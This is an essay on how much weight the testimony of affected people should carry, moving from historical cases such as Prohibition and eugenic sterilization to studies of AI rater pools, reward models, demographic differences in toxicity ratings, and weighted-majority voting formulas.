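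Both groups said they were defending the home. *The End of Gender Solidarity*, a history of Sabin's organization, argues that the organization's members shared this aim with Prohibition's female supporters but objected to the state's use of force. The two groups therefore disagreed partly about facts, such as whether the law reduced drunkenness, and partly about what a government may forbid.

Comparing 12 million with one million doesn't show that women favored Prohibition. A federation can count every member of every group that joins it, including women who never thought about the question and women who belonged to several groups. Sabin's organization had to recruit its members for this one cause. *Time* suspected that some of them had joined mainly to associate with society ladies, and reported that rural women bitterly resented women like Sabin. The magazine was mocking her followers,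 but it may have identified a case of elite capture.

Stake weighting would give heavy weight to the wife of a violent drinker, whom the law might protect, and also to the mother of a boy whom bootleg liquor might poison. Neither organization's total shows how many such women it had. Without that information, stake weighting gives no answer, even though millions of affected people had apparently stated their opinions.

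The right answer is also less certain here than for slavery. Few Americans want national Prohibition back, but people can think it failed without thinking the women who asked for it were wrong about the harm drinking did. Sabin's change of mind is better evidence than either membership total because she had lived with the policy before rejecting it. But Boole and Peabody had lived with it too and still supported it.

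### Should complaints count for more than approval?

A narrower rule that gives affected people's complaints about a practice more weight than their approval of it might avoid some of these failures. It would rightly have led listeners to give less weight to slaves' praise of their masters and to parents' signatures on sterilization forms, since fear or pressure had made both unreliable.

The rule also improves on a simple count of the preferences in Todd's survey, which would have kept children in factories. A listener who attended to the complaints would have learned that teachers were beating children and teaching them in a language many could hardly follow.

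But the same answer can be a complaint about one thing and approval of another. When the girl in the attic said schools were worse, she was complaining about school and, by comparison, approving of the factory. A factory owner could have used the rule to argue that the state should leave her where she was. A complaint is often good evidence that something is wrong with a practice, but weaker evidence that the available alternative is better.

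Affected people also complain on both sides. In the suffrage debate, some women complained that the law shut them out of politics, while others complained that reformers were about to impose a duty on them. Women complained about saloons before Prohibition and about bootleggers during it. In such disputes the rule strengthens both sides, so it doesn't settle which is right.

People don't complain about harms they don't know they have suffered. A child with early tuberculosis might feel well, and some women did not know that a surgeon had sterilized them. If officials relied on complaints, the best-hidden abuses would look the most acceptable.

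Giving more weight to the affected does the most harm when complaining is easy. Slaveholders could publish their complaints in newspapers and make speeches about them in Congress, and their neighbors admired them for it. Suppose that 95 of every 100 slaveholders would have protested if abolition had wronged them, and that just as many would have protested if it had only cost them money. The likelihood ratio is then 0.95 / 0.95, or 1, so a protest is no evidence either way about whether abolition wronged them.

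This suggests giving extra weight to statements that people make despite some harm to themselves, whether or not they are complaints. Approval can then be strong evidence too. If a patient's friends had all condemned sterilization and she publicly defended her own, listeners would have good reason to believe she was glad of it. But courage shows only that a person is sincere. Some women bravely defended Prohibition long after it had become unpopular, which doesn't show that they were right about it.

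### Who counts as affected

A rule that gives more power to affected people gives everyone a reason to claim to be affected. Slaveholders said that abolition would ruin them. Eugenicists spoke for the taxpayers who supported state institutions, and for future generations who they said would inherit other people's defects. In an older example that Brighouse and Fleurbaey mention, states denied the vote to people without property, partly on the ground that only taxpayers had a stake in political decisions. This was a kind of stake weighting, but it excluded poor people whom the laws could send to prison.

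If "affected" is defined very widely, counting only the affected becomes the same as counting everyone equally. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* argues that Goodin's expansive reading of the principle is the only coherent one, but that the principle then can't be used to draw the boundaries of an electorate, as its supporters wanted. It also points out that the principle excludes people as well as including them. A northern abolitionist whose own life was unaffected by slavery would have had no say in ending it.

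One alternative, the all-subjected principle, is to count the people a law binds rather than everyone it affects. An advantage is that governments keep records of whom they claim to rule. But Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) conclude in *Enfranchising all subjected* that even the best version of the principle has serious difficulties, and that the all-affected principle would have to supplement it.

The best reply is to let everyone claim a stake and then examine the claims. Some depend on facts that an investigator can check. The eugenicists' claim to be protecting future generations, for example, depended on a theory of heredity that turned out to be wrong. Other claims concern the size of a loss, and an investigator can ask how large the loss would have to be to change the result. With ten enslaved people for every slaveholder, a slaveholder's average stake would have to be more than ten times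 an enslaved person's, and it is very hard to believe that losing one's workers is ten times as bad as being owned.

This test is less reassuring about sterilization, because very small stakes can add up. Suppose that an operation costs a patient 1,000 units of well-being and saves each of a million taxpayers 0.002 units. The taxpayers' combined gain is 2,000 units, so stake weighting approves the operation:

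1,000,000 × 0.002 = 2,000

Giving priority to badly off people raises the number of taxpayers needed to outweigh the patient's interests, but some number will always be enough. Angell and Huseby avoid this conclusion by adding a limit. They think people's equal moral worth forbids sacrificing some people's vital interests to benefit others, except in extreme cases. This limit is plausible and would have protected the patient, but it is a moral right that applies before anyone weighs testimony, so a society that recognized it would not have needed to survey patients to know that it should not sterilize them by force.

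### The choice of cases

Slavery, eugenic sterilization and the exclusion of women from voting are famous wrongs, and historians have spent decades recovering what the affected people said about them. A rule that gives more weight to the affected is likely to look good when tested on such cases. Cases where affected people objected to a practice and nearly everyone still thinks they were mistaken seldom get the same attention.

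The cases of child labor and Prohibition reduce this bias without removing it. A generous scorer might credit the people whom a practice or plan most restricted with the right answer on slavery, sterilization, suffrage and colonization. Child labor would then count as a failure and Prohibition as undecided, which makes four right out of five. Someone who tossed a coin for each case would do at least that well about 19% of the time:

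(5 + 1) / 32 = 0.19

Even this calculation is too favorable, because nobody chose the cases at random.

A fairer test would fix the list of cases before anyone looked at the results. For instance, a researcher could take every social question that one state put to a referendum over a century, including the many now forgotten. One team would record what affected people said at the time, and another would judge the policies without seeing that testimony. The researcher would still have to leave out questions that people still argue about, which are the ones where a rule would be most useful.

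Anderson proposes judging how a society changed its norms instead of assuming that the result was right, which offers some protection against hindsight. Prohibition suits this approach well because Americans tried it for thirteen years, saw the results and reversed it. Some women who had once supported it were among those who changed their minds. Repeal is therefore more credible as an example of learning than a change that nobody could test in practice. But learning was not the only reason for repeal. By 1933 the country was in a depression and badly wanted the tax revenue from alcohol.

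### Those who cannot speak

Infants, animals and people not yet born have interests but can't testify about them, so a rule that counts only testimony would give those interests no weight. Brighouse and Fleurbaey therefore start from the broader principle that everyone's interests deserve effective representation in proportion to their stakes. People who can represent themselves should do so. Anyone else's share of power should go to the trustee most likely to take proper account of their interests.

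Brighouse and Fleurbaey don't assume that the trustee should be a relative. Parents usually know what their own child needs this week, but Brighouse and Fleurbaey doubt that parents judge children's long-term political interests better than other adults do, so they would let the whole electorate represent children on the main political questions. They say the same, more firmly, about future generations. The case of the father in the lumber mill supports their caution. He loved his son and knew him far better than Todd did, but it was Todd who insisted on a doctor.

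The danger is that a trustee can speak very confidently for someone who will never contradict him. California's superintendents believed they were acting for patients who could not judge for themselves. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would let a society treat people as incompetent only if it measured competence in ways it could publicly defend. They suspect that modern societies are too quick to treat people with cognitive disabilities as incompetent. Many patients at Pacific Colony would have passed any reasonable test of competence.

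A good trustee should have little to gain personally and should base his claims on evidence others can check. Such evidence often exists even when the affected can't speak. A nurse can tell from an infant's behavior that it is in pain. Researchers can find out what an animal wants by seeing how hard it will work for it, although, as with the working children, what it wants may not be good for its health. If a person can speak even a little, what she says should limit what a trustee may claim on her behalf.

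People not yet born are the hardest case because they can neither testify nor show what they want through their behavior. Trustees can reasonably assume that whoever lives a century from now will need clean water and a stable climate. But eugenicists often said that sterilization would spare children from being born to unfit parents, and if the operation succeeded, those children would never exist. Philosophers disagree about whether preventing a life can benefit the person who would have lived it. Even if it can, a trustee would have to show that the life would have been worse than never living, and a mother's low score on an intelligence test is not evidence of that.

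## Do raters from the affected group judge AI outputs differently?

AI developers already collect something like testimony on a very large scale from raters, the people whose judgments they use to train a system. It would hardly matter whom developers asked if raters from the group a text concerns judged it as everyone else does. Most studies find that these raters differ a little from others on average and disagree a great deal among themselves.

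### From ratings to a reward model

The usual method has four steps:

1. A rater reads a question and two answers that the system has produced, and picks the better one. Some projects ask for a score instead, such as how harmful a text is from 1 to 5.
2. The developers collect many thousands of these judgments, often from several raters for each question.
3. They train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers raters would prefer. It gives every answer a number.
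4. They adjust the original system until it tends to produce answers with high numbers.

The raters never see most of the questions the finished system will answer. The reward model extends their judgments to new cases, so a few raters can influence a very large number of answers.

Suppose ten raters, two of them disabled, compare two answers to a question about disability. The other eight prefer answer A, but the two disabled raters prefer answer B because A contains a remark they find demeaning. If the developers record only the majority's preference, their data will be the same as if all ten had preferred A.

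The developers could keep all ten choices. Reward models commonly assume that the chance of a rater preferring A depends on the difference between the two answers' rewards, r<sub>A</sub> and r<sub>B</sub>:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(r<sub>A</sub> − r<sub>B</sub>)</sup>)

To match raters who choose A eight times out of ten, the reward model must score A higher than B by ln(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.39. It then correctly predicts that a fifth of raters would prefer B. The disabled raters' objection reduces A's lead, but A still has the higher reward, so training pushes the system toward A.

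Averaging scores can hide the objection too. If eight raters give a text 1 out of 5 for harm and two give it 5, the average is 1.8. The average is also 1.8 if eight raters give it 2 and two give it 1, though then nobody thought the text seriously harmful. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) points out that majority voting necessarily hides differences among groups with few members in the rater pool. One example is older adults, whose views on aging can differ from those of the mostly younger people who rate texts online.

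Raters choosing between two answers also can't show that they object to something both answers share. Recruiting disabled raters, for example, would achieve little if both answers in every pair contained the same demeaning remark. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that a language model's default answers to a question are too alike for developers to learn much about how people's preferences differ. The researchers built the Community Alignment dataset from answers they had deliberately made different. Two-thirds of its comparisons are in languages other than English, and at least ten people judged answers to each of 2,582 prompts.

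### Early comparisons of rater pools

*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) compared three pools of American raters: African Americans, LGBTQ people, and a control pool of people who were neither. Five raters from each pool judged whether each of 25,500 comments from news sites was "toxic," meaning rude or disrespectful enough to make people leave a discussion. The researchers had chosen two-thirds of the comments because they mentioned one of the two groups.

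On average the pools hardly differed. Control raters' odds of calling a comment toxic were 0.957 times those of LGBTQ raters. If LGBTQ raters called 10% of comments toxic, control raters would have called about 9.6% toxic. The difference between African American and control raters was even smaller and not statistically significant. These two pools differed more on threats, where the control pool's odds were 0.714 times the African American pool's, but the raters saw few threats. African American raters were slightly less likely than control raters to call a comment an insult.

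The averages hid disagreements about particular comments. For about 12% of comments, a specialized pool's average differed from the control pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale. These differences went in both directions. One comment complained sarcastically that a white man who had shot two police officers would be called mentally ill rather than a terrorist. All the control raters called it toxic, and none of the African American raters did. Another comment said a news story had failed to mention that a killer was black and his victims white, and the two pools' judgments of it were reversed.

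Goyal and colleagues picked these examples from the hundred comments with the largest differences, so they are not typical. With only five raters in each pool, some large gaps would arise by chance, and the study had no second control pool for estimating how many. About 71% of the comments with large gaps mentioned one of the groups, compared with about half of those on which the pools agreed exactly. This suggests that the raters' identity mattered, but any two pools of raters might disagree more about comments on race or sexuality, whatever their identities.

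The researchers also trained a toxicity detector on each pool's judgments and scored it by how often it ranked a toxic comment above a harmless one. The LGBTQ pool's detector scored higher than the control pool's on one standard test (0.792 to 0.746) but lower on another (0.869 to 0.903). Other people had decided which comments in these tests were toxic, so the scores partly measure how closely each pool agreed with those people.

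If five raters came at random from the American population, most panels would have no LGBTQ member at all. Using the population share of 4.5% that Goyal and colleagues cite, the chance is 79%:

0.955<sup>5</sup> = 0.79

Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, tried to work around such gaps by predicting what the missing raters would have said. One part of their system predicted which group a comment targeted. Another used a person's demographic details and answers to a short survey about life online to predict how that person would rate the comment. On a five-point scale of offensiveness, the system's predictions of the target group's average rating were off by 0.59 points, compared with 0.76 for a system given no information about the raters.

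That is a 22% improvement, but demographic details supplied only part of the information. The most useful fact about a rater was whether they thought toxic posts were a problem, followed by race. Neither improved predictions much alone. A system given only a rater's race predicted individual ratings no better than one given only the text. Fleisig and colleagues recommend using such predictions to find comments that members of the group should review, because a prediction can't replace asking them.

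In the same year, *DICES Dataset* (2023) moved the question from online comments to chatbots, asking a large and varied pool of raters whether a chatbot's replies were safe. According to *SimBench* (2025), a test of how well language models imitate people, the larger part of the dataset contains 990 conversations in which people had tried to provoke the chatbot, with about 72 responses to each question from a pool of 173 raters in the United States and India. With that many responses, researchers can distinguish a reply that everyone finds slightly worrying from one that a minority finds alarming. The dataset records raters' country, age, gender and education, but these details do not show whether a rater had ever suffered the harm that a conversation involved.

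### Disabled raters on ableist comments

In *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2024) chose raters by whether they were disabled. They collected 175 ableist comments, which demean people for being disabled, and 25 comments that were not ableist. 130 disabled and 60 non-disabled Americans each scored up to ten comments on a scale of 1 to 10. The researchers put the same questions to four large language models, all versions from 2024 or earlier that developers have since replaced.

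| Average score | Toxicity of ableist comments | Ableism of ableist comments | Ableism of other comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled raters | 7.07 | 7.15 | 2.23 |
| Non-disabled raters | 6.01 | 6.19 | 2.25 |
| GPT-4 | 6.28 | 7.73 | 2.61 |
| Gemini | 5.32 | 5.49 | 1.78 |
| Claude | 6.50 | 8.23 | 3.62 |
| Llama | 6.91 | 7.34 | 3.21 |

Disabled raters scored the ableist comments about one point higher than non-disabled raters did, but scored the other comments almost the same. If they had just been quicker to see ableism everywhere, both sets of scores would have been higher. Nelson found a similar pattern in which Black students recognized more real incidents of racism but did not believe more invented ones.

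However, the comparison is less independent than Nelson's, because Phutane and colleagues found many of the ableist comments by searching for posts in which disabled people had called something ableist. The disabled raters were therefore partly agreeing with other disabled people, and historical records can't be used to check who was right. Some of the 25 other comments had nothing to do with disability, so they were easy to recognize as not ableist.

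Disabled raters and the language models disagreed most about remarks that sound kind. For example, disabled raters gave "You should consider it a gift, autism makes you smart" an average of 9.67 for toxicity, while GPT-4 gave it 3.80. The models also rated some comments as more harmful than disabled raters did. One comment warned readers that a common word for people with dwarfism is a slur. Claude scored it 6.6 for ableism, while disabled raters scored it 1.33. A filter built on Claude's scores might have removed this comment even though it defended disabled people.

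Disabled raters were also sometimes more forgiving than the models. One commenter prayed that God would take away the recipient's wheelchair forever. Gemini called the comment extremely malicious, but one disabled participant thought that people who say such things may not realize that someone can need a wheelchair permanently. Unlike scores, these explanations give developers reasons they can assess and apply to other cases.

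Nearly all of this study's evidence comes from one country, and most participants were white. *Disability Across Cultures* (2025) has since extended the method to comments in Hindi and to 45 disabled people in India.

### Screening raters for experience

A rater's identity is often only a rough guide to what that person has lived through. In *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) therefore screened 104 raters for direct experience of the subject they would judge: migration, belonging to a minority religion, or being part of a gender or sexual minority. Half had the relevant experience. Each rated ten ambiguous posts that could pass for ordinary political opinion. The researchers wrote the posts so that people with experience of the targeted group would plausibly read them differently.

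Raters with experience found the posts more relevant to them than the other raters did (3.38 versus 2.97 out of 5). But the two groups did not differ significantly in how harmful they thought the posts were. This is surprising, because the posts should have made a difference more likely.

It is weaker evidence that no difference exists. With 52 raters in each group, a true gap of a fifth of a standard deviation would have reached statistical significance only about one time in six. Seven of the raters recruited as lacking experience also reported having some.

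Munir and colleagues found a clearer effect from reminding people of their experience. Before rating any posts, 60 participants talked briefly with a language model about how the subject had affected their lives. The model turned their answers into a first-person account they could consult while rating. These participants rated the posts as more harmful than the other 44 did (3.12 versus 2.78 on a five-point scale) and agreed with one another less.

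The conversation may have brought relevant knowledge to mind, or it may have led participants to think the researchers expected them to find harm. Munir and colleagues cite the increased disagreement as evidence against the second explanation, since a shared hint should have made participants' answers more alike. But disagreement would also increase if some participants took the hint and others ignored it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues more generally that the same person may judge differently under different working conditions. A developer who recruits affected raters and then rushes them through hundreds of texts may miss much of what they know.

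In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI system from 0 to 100, and measured many of the raters' traits. People with more experience of online toxicity tended to give higher ratings, and this experience was among the strongest predictors. The researchers did not retain race and sexual orientation when they selected useful predictors, although both seemed to matter in combination with particular kinds of harm.

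Even so, the raters' traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, compared with 27.3% for features of the requests. This comparison somewhat understates the influence of traits, because the researchers chose requests ranging from harmless to plainly dangerous, and any group of raters would have scored some much higher than others. The result is still a reason not to expect a rater's background, including experience that sounds relevant, to explain too much about their ratings.

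In *Just a strange pic* (2025), raters judged whether AI-generated images would harm them and whether the images would harm others. Women gave higher scores than men on both questions, but they were not reacting mainly to images of women, so being the subject of a text or image does not always explain a group difference. Asking the two questions separately is a good idea because raters report on themselves in the first and guess about other people in the second.

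### Why group averages predict individuals poorly

The strongest contrary evidence comes from Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*. They combined five datasets in which 2,614 American raters had judged texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. They trained a language model, built like many reward models, to predict each person's ratings. Along with the text, some versions received the rater's age, gender, race and education, while others received only a number identifying the rater.

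The demographic details seemed to help when the model had already seen other ratings by the same people. The identifying number helped much more, and adding demographics to it made no real difference. Demographic details were almost useless for predicting the ratings of new people.

Orlikowski and colleagues found that the apparent improvement from adding demographic details came mainly from raters with a combination of traits that nobody else in the data shared. If only one rater was an Asian woman in her sixties with a graduate degree, that description identified her as well as an ID number would have. The model was learning how she rated, and very little about how Asian women or older people rate.

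This may also explain why Fleisig and colleagues got a more encouraging result. In their data, over 90% of the combinations of demographic and survey answers belonged to a single person. They split the data by comment rather than by rater, so most people in the test data were probably in the training data too. However, giving their model rater ID numbers did not help it. They suspected that the model used numbers less well than descriptions in words, but nobody has settled the disagreement.

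Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, found another reason for caution about earlier reports of group differences. One person usually rates many texts. If a single older rater finds nearly everything offensive and rates fifty comments, treating those ratings as independent may make older people in general seem easily offended. When Maurer and colleagues accounted for each person's rating habits in two datasets on hate speech and offensiveness, no demographic trait or attitude had a reliable effect by itself. Some traits did matter for particular texts. In the offensiveness data, for example, hateful words raised older raters' scores more than younger raters'.

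None of this means that groups never differ on average. An earlier paper, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, explains the poor predictions by the ecological fallacy, the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group's average is true of its members. A numerical example shows how large the gap between the two can be. Let p be the share of raters who belong to the affected group, and let d be the difference between the groups' averages, measured in standard deviations within a group. Knowing which group each rater belongs to then explains this share of the variation in ratings:

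p(1 − p)d² / (1 + p(1 − p)d²)

Suppose a fifth of the raters are affected and rate a text half a standard deviation more harmful than the others do. Group membership then explains 0.04 / 1.04, or less than 4%, of the variance in ratings. If the ratings in each group follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen affected rater would give a higher score than a randomly chosen unaffected one only about 64% of the time. Yet the difference would be easy to detect in a study with 200 raters from each group, because it would be about five times the standard error, the typical size of a chance fluctuation.

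A developer can therefore learn something from the average score of many disabled raters that one disabled rater's score would not reveal. Hiring one member of a group to speak for it is a poor method, even if that member is completely honest. The same arithmetic limits how much representation can change the average rating. In this example, increasing the share of affected raters from zero to a fifth of the pool would raise the average by only a tenth of a standard deviation.

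The studies by Orlikowski and colleagues also do little to test the most relevant case, in which raters judge content about their own group. They recorded four broad traits, and most of the tasks, such as judging the politeness of workplace emails, had nothing to do with any rater's group. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on raters' disagreements, concludes that demographic traits predict ratings inconsistently on less socially charged tasks. A disabled rater might still judge remarks about disability differently from other raters, even if she rates emails as they do.

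### Language models as stand-ins

Because affected raters can be hard to recruit, some researchers instruct a language model to answer as a member of the group would. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) tested this in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, using 23 publicly downloadable models and three of the five tasks that Orlikowski and colleagues had assembled. Without instructions about identity, the models' ratings were closest to those of white and college-educated raters.

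Black raters scored comments as slightly more offensive than raters in general did, by 0.052 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about a fifth of a step on the five-point scale they used. When the researchers told models trained to follow instructions to answer as a Black rater, the average score rose by 0.080, more than the actual difference. Telling the models to answer as a woman raised it by 0.039, although women's actual ratings differed from the overall average by only 0.003.

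The instruction also made those models' ratings of offensiveness less like those of real Black raters than when the researchers didn't mention race. Models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions did not show this effect, so that training may be the cause. Larger models in this set were no better at adopting a group's viewpoint, though the largest had 70 billion parameters and bigger commercial systems might do better. A developer who used such a model in place of real raters would be giving weight to a stereotype of the affected group while believing that the group had been consulted.

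### Offense, safety and moral judgment

Most of these studies asked whether a text was offensive, toxic, harmful or unsafe. Such a rating can combine a report of how the text affects people with a moral judgment about it. A disabled rater who gives a remark 9 out of 10 may mean that it would hurt her, that it would hurt most disabled people, or that nobody should say it. Other disabled people can confirm or correct her guess about how it would affect them, but a survey of feelings can't establish whether anyone should say it.

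The studies therefore show how far groups' judgments differ, but they don't show whose moral judgment is correct. Fleisig and colleagues argue that members of a targeted group are usually well placed to say whether a statement harms them, because they have the relevant experience and would bear the harm. That is a reasonable starting point, but their experiment assumed it and did not test it. They measured success by how closely the system predicted the group's ratings, and a system could predict those ratings perfectly even if the group was mistaken.

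Users also ask chatbots moral questions that are not about offensive language, such as whether parents may ever have a disabled daughter sterilized. Disabled raters and parents who care for disabled children are both affected by this question, and they might answer it differently. Skill at noticing condescending remarks about wheelchairs is relevant to part of the question, because condescension toward disabled people has often influenced the answer. But the question also requires weighing the daughter's interests against her parents', and none of these studies tested whether disabled raters do that better.

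## How could AI raters be chosen and weighted by how far a practice affects them?

A developer who wants to learn from affected people needs to look for them in several places, ask them for more than an overall score, and have a good reason for the weight each answer gets.

Suppose a state is considering a rule that would let two doctors medicate a psychiatric patient for up to fourteen days despite his refusal if they agreed that he was severely ill and did not understand that he needed treatment. They would not have to think him dangerous. People will ask a chatbot whether this rule is right, and its developer wants to train it on good judgments. The example is hard because listeners often discount what psychiatric patients say, and because patients disagree with one another.

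Chatbots answer mental health questions differently depending on who asks. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) gave 41 language models the same clinical information as if it came from a clinician, from a caregiver or from the person concerned. Many models gave clinicians something like a professional consultation and gave everyone else hedged, simplified advice. Whether the rule is right doesn't depend on who is asking, though a doctor and a patient may well need different information. After training, the developer should therefore ask the chatbot the same question as a patient, as a parent and as a psychiatrist, and compare the answers.

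### Who has a stake in the rule

The first job is to list the people whose lives the rule would change and what each group could gain or lose.

| Group | Main stake | What they can report |
|---|---|---|
| People whom doctors have treated against their will | Control of their bodies, liberty, health | What the treatment was like and what followed |
| People who were severely ill and went untreated | Health, housing, sometimes survival | What going without treatment did to them |
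| Parents, partners and children of patients | Safety, time, their relationship with the patient | What happened at home and how they tried to get help |
| Nurses and doctors | Injury, distress, authority over patients | What happens on wards |
| Taxpayers and neighbors | Money, a small change in risk | Little, in most cases |

The second group is easy to forget because hospitals have no record of treatment that a patient didn't get. A man who lost his home during an untreated psychosis may wish that somebody had overruled him. Some people who belong on the list can't answer. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) suggests that dedicated representatives might speak for those whose preferences are hard to learn, such as small children. But a patient who is too ill to answer today may be able to answer next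 month, and waiting for him is better than appointing someone to guess.

The developer should record the kind of stake each group has as well as its size, so that many small savings to taxpayers can't outweigh a patient's interest in refusing an injection. It would also help to publish the list of groups before collecting opinions and to let groups left off it argue for being added.

### Finding raters through several channels

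Conitzer and colleagues start from everyone an AI system will affect. When developers can't ask them all, they could choose a representative sample, as organizers of citizens' assemblies do, or let those affected elect representatives. In practice, developers have mostly hired raters through online labor platforms such as Mechanical Turk.

Hospitals keep patients' names confidential, so a developer can't easily draw a random sample of people whom doctors have treated by force. Every practical way of finding them favors some over others. A hospital that forwards invitations may choose patients who left on good terms. A patients' rights group will know people angry enough to join it, while a family organization will mostly know patients who still speak to their families. Suppose 30% of the former patients recruited through the hospital call their treatment unjustified, compared with 80% of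 those recruited through the rights group. Recruiting equal numbers from each would give an average of 55%, but a different mix would give a different average. The developer should report both groups' percentages and look for a third source.

A general population survey with a screening question is the best third source, but it is expensive. If one adult in a hundred has had such treatment, researchers would need to screen about 6,000 people to find 60 who have. Even a small group found this way would help show which of the other two sources was less typical.

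### Asking for reports, preferences and verdicts separately

An overall rating of the rule would mix together answers to several different questions. A former patient could instead answer these:

- **Report:** Did staff hold you down to give you medication, and what did they tell you about it?
- **Prediction:** If this rule passed, would you be less likely to go to a hospital when you felt unwell?
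- **Preference:** In another crisis, would you want doctors to be able to overrule you?
- **Verdict:** Should the state let doctors do this to other people?

Someone could consistently answer yes to the third question and no to the fourth, just as a woman could want the vote for others but not for herself. The prediction needs its own question because people's views of a rule depend partly on what they expect it to cause. *Chain of Alignment* (2024) warns that asking the public to judge rules directly mixes these expectations with their preferences about the outcomes. If a mother supports the rule because she thinks it will keep her son out of prison, a developer can check whether similar rules have done so.

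Developers also have different reasons for listening to each kind of answer. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that raters can extend the designers' judgments, provide evidence, or exercise authority. He recommends splitting a rating into separate dimensions and choosing the role that suits each. A former patient's account of a ward is evidence. Her wish about her own future treatment has some authority, even if other people think it unwise. Her verdict on the rule for everybody is also evidence, and she could be wrong.

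Raters should also give reasons. A developer can't learn how to improve the rule from a thumbs-down alone, but could respond to "nobody told me what drug I was getting" by adding a duty to inform patients. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) describes a method for turning such reasons into principles for a language model, keeping the principles that best predict which answers raters prefer. When people give general statements about values, the method favors the statements closest to the center of what everyone said. That is a reasonable way to look for consensus, but it could easily discard a complaint that only a few former patients know enough to make.

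### Checking reports and showing disagreement

Some reports can be checked against ward logs, prescriptions and inspection findings. If a patient says that staff restrained him four times and the log shows only one restraint, the log may be wrong, because the staff wrote it and may have had reasons to leave things out. The developer could ask other patients from the same ward or compare the log with those of similar hospitals. Nurses' reports of assaults by patients need the same checking. If no record survives, the developer can keep the report and mark it as unconfirmed.

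The developer should then show the verdicts by group and by recruitment channel before combining them. It's also useful to know how easily the combined answer would change. Suppose that 30% of former patients, 70% of relatives and 65% of staff approve of the rule. A panel of twelve with four seats for each group would approve it on average, by 55%. If two seats moved from relatives to former patients, approval would fall to 48%:

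(6 × 0.30 + 2 × 0.70 + 4 × 0.65) / 12 = 0.48

A reader who sees both numbers will know that the answer depends on how the developer allocated two seats. A chatbot trained on these judgments should probably explain the disagreement to users instead of telling them the rule is acceptable.

Conflicting preferences don't always have to be combined into one rule. If some patients want doctors to overrule them in a crisis and others don't, the state could let each person sign a statement of their choice while they are well. The panel would still have to judge what doctors may do to people who signed nothing.

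### The best weights for a yes-or-no question

If that remaining question has a right answer, there is a known way to weight the raters. Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush worked it out in 1982, and Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, restate it. Let p be a rater's chance of giving the right answer. If yes and no are equally likely to be right at the outset and the raters' errors are independent, the rule most likely to be right gives each vote the weight

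w = ln(p / (1 − p))

and picks the answer with the larger total. Each vote multiplies the odds in favor of an answer by p / (1 − p), and adding the logarithms has the same effect as multiplying the odds. A rater who is right half the time gets a weight of zero, like a coin toss. A rater who is right less than half the time gets a negative weight, so the rule counts that vote for the opposite answer.

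The formula has no term for stakes, so a person's stake adds weight only if it makes that person more accurate. Someone could still argue that former patients deserve more say out of fairness, but that would be an argument about authority, which the formula can't support.

Suppose three former patients and eight other people vote on the rule. Each former patient is right 70% of the time, and each of the others 55%. The weights are then 0.85 and 0.20, so one former patient counts as much as about 4.2 of the others. If the former patients split two to one, the others can outvote the two only if at least seven of the eight vote against them. If all three agree, the others can't outvote them even if all eight vote together.

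The table gives the chance that the group reaches the right answer. In the last two columns, the weights stay the same in every row, as they would if the developer believed that the former patients were right 70% of the time and independent of one another.

| The three affected raters | Equal vote | Affected alone | Optimal weights for 0.7 and 0.55 | Affected votes count three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
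| Right 70% of the time, independent | 73% | 78% | 79% | 79% |
| Right 40% of the time, independent | 52% | 35% | 37% | 42% |
| Right 70% of the time, always agree | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

In the first row, the optimal weights raise the chance of a right answer from 73.5% to 78.8%. If the former patients are right only 40% of the time, the same weights lower it from 52.5% to 37.4%. The possible loss is nearly three times the possible gain, so a developer should choose these weights over an equal vote only if he is at least 74% sure that the first row, rather than the 40% figure, describes the former patients.

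Smaller weights are safer. Counting each former patient's vote three times does almost as well as the optimal weights when the former patients are good judges, and does less damage when they aren't. Tripling their votes is worth doing if the developer is about 67% sure they are good judges.

Recruiting more affected raters helps only if they tend to be right. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) restates the old result that a larger group becomes less reliable when each member is right less than half the time. If former patients were each right 40% of the time, their majority verdict would be right 35% of the time with three patients and 29% with seven.

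In the last row, one organization has chosen all three former patients and they always agree, so their three votes carry no more information than one. This is a likely result of elite capture and the best reason to recruit through several channels. The developer gains nothing by giving these votes extra weight, even though they look like a unanimous verdict from the people most affected.

### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

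Nobody knows a rater's true accuracy, p, on moral questions. Even where an answer key exists, estimating p takes a lot of data. The obvious estimate is the share of test questions the rater answered correctly. A rater whose true accuracy is 70% could easily get 12 or 16 right out of 20, and the formula would then give her a weight of 0.41 or 1.39. If the test had only one question and she got it right, her estimated accuracy would be 100% and her weight infinite. For small samples, Berend and Kontorovich study a simpler weight, the estimated accuracy minus one half. They point out that when the true accuracies are unknown, no rule is best for every value those accuracies might have.

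Developers often judge raters by how often they agree with the others, but this can go badly wrong. *Towards Group Learning* (2022) models a judge with competence p<sub>j</sub> who has to estimate the competence p<sub>e</sub> of an expert. The judge's estimate is

p<sub>j</sub>p<sub>e</sub> + (1 − p<sub>j</sub>)(1 − p<sub>e</sub>)

Suppose most people share a prejudice about psychiatric patients, so a typical rater is right about rules affecting them only 40% of the time. If raters answer yes-or-no questions independently, a former patient who is right 70% of the time will agree with a typical rater 46% of the time, while someone who shares the prejudice will agree 52% of the time. A developer who scored raters by agreement would therefore trust the former patient less, even though the former patient is right more often.

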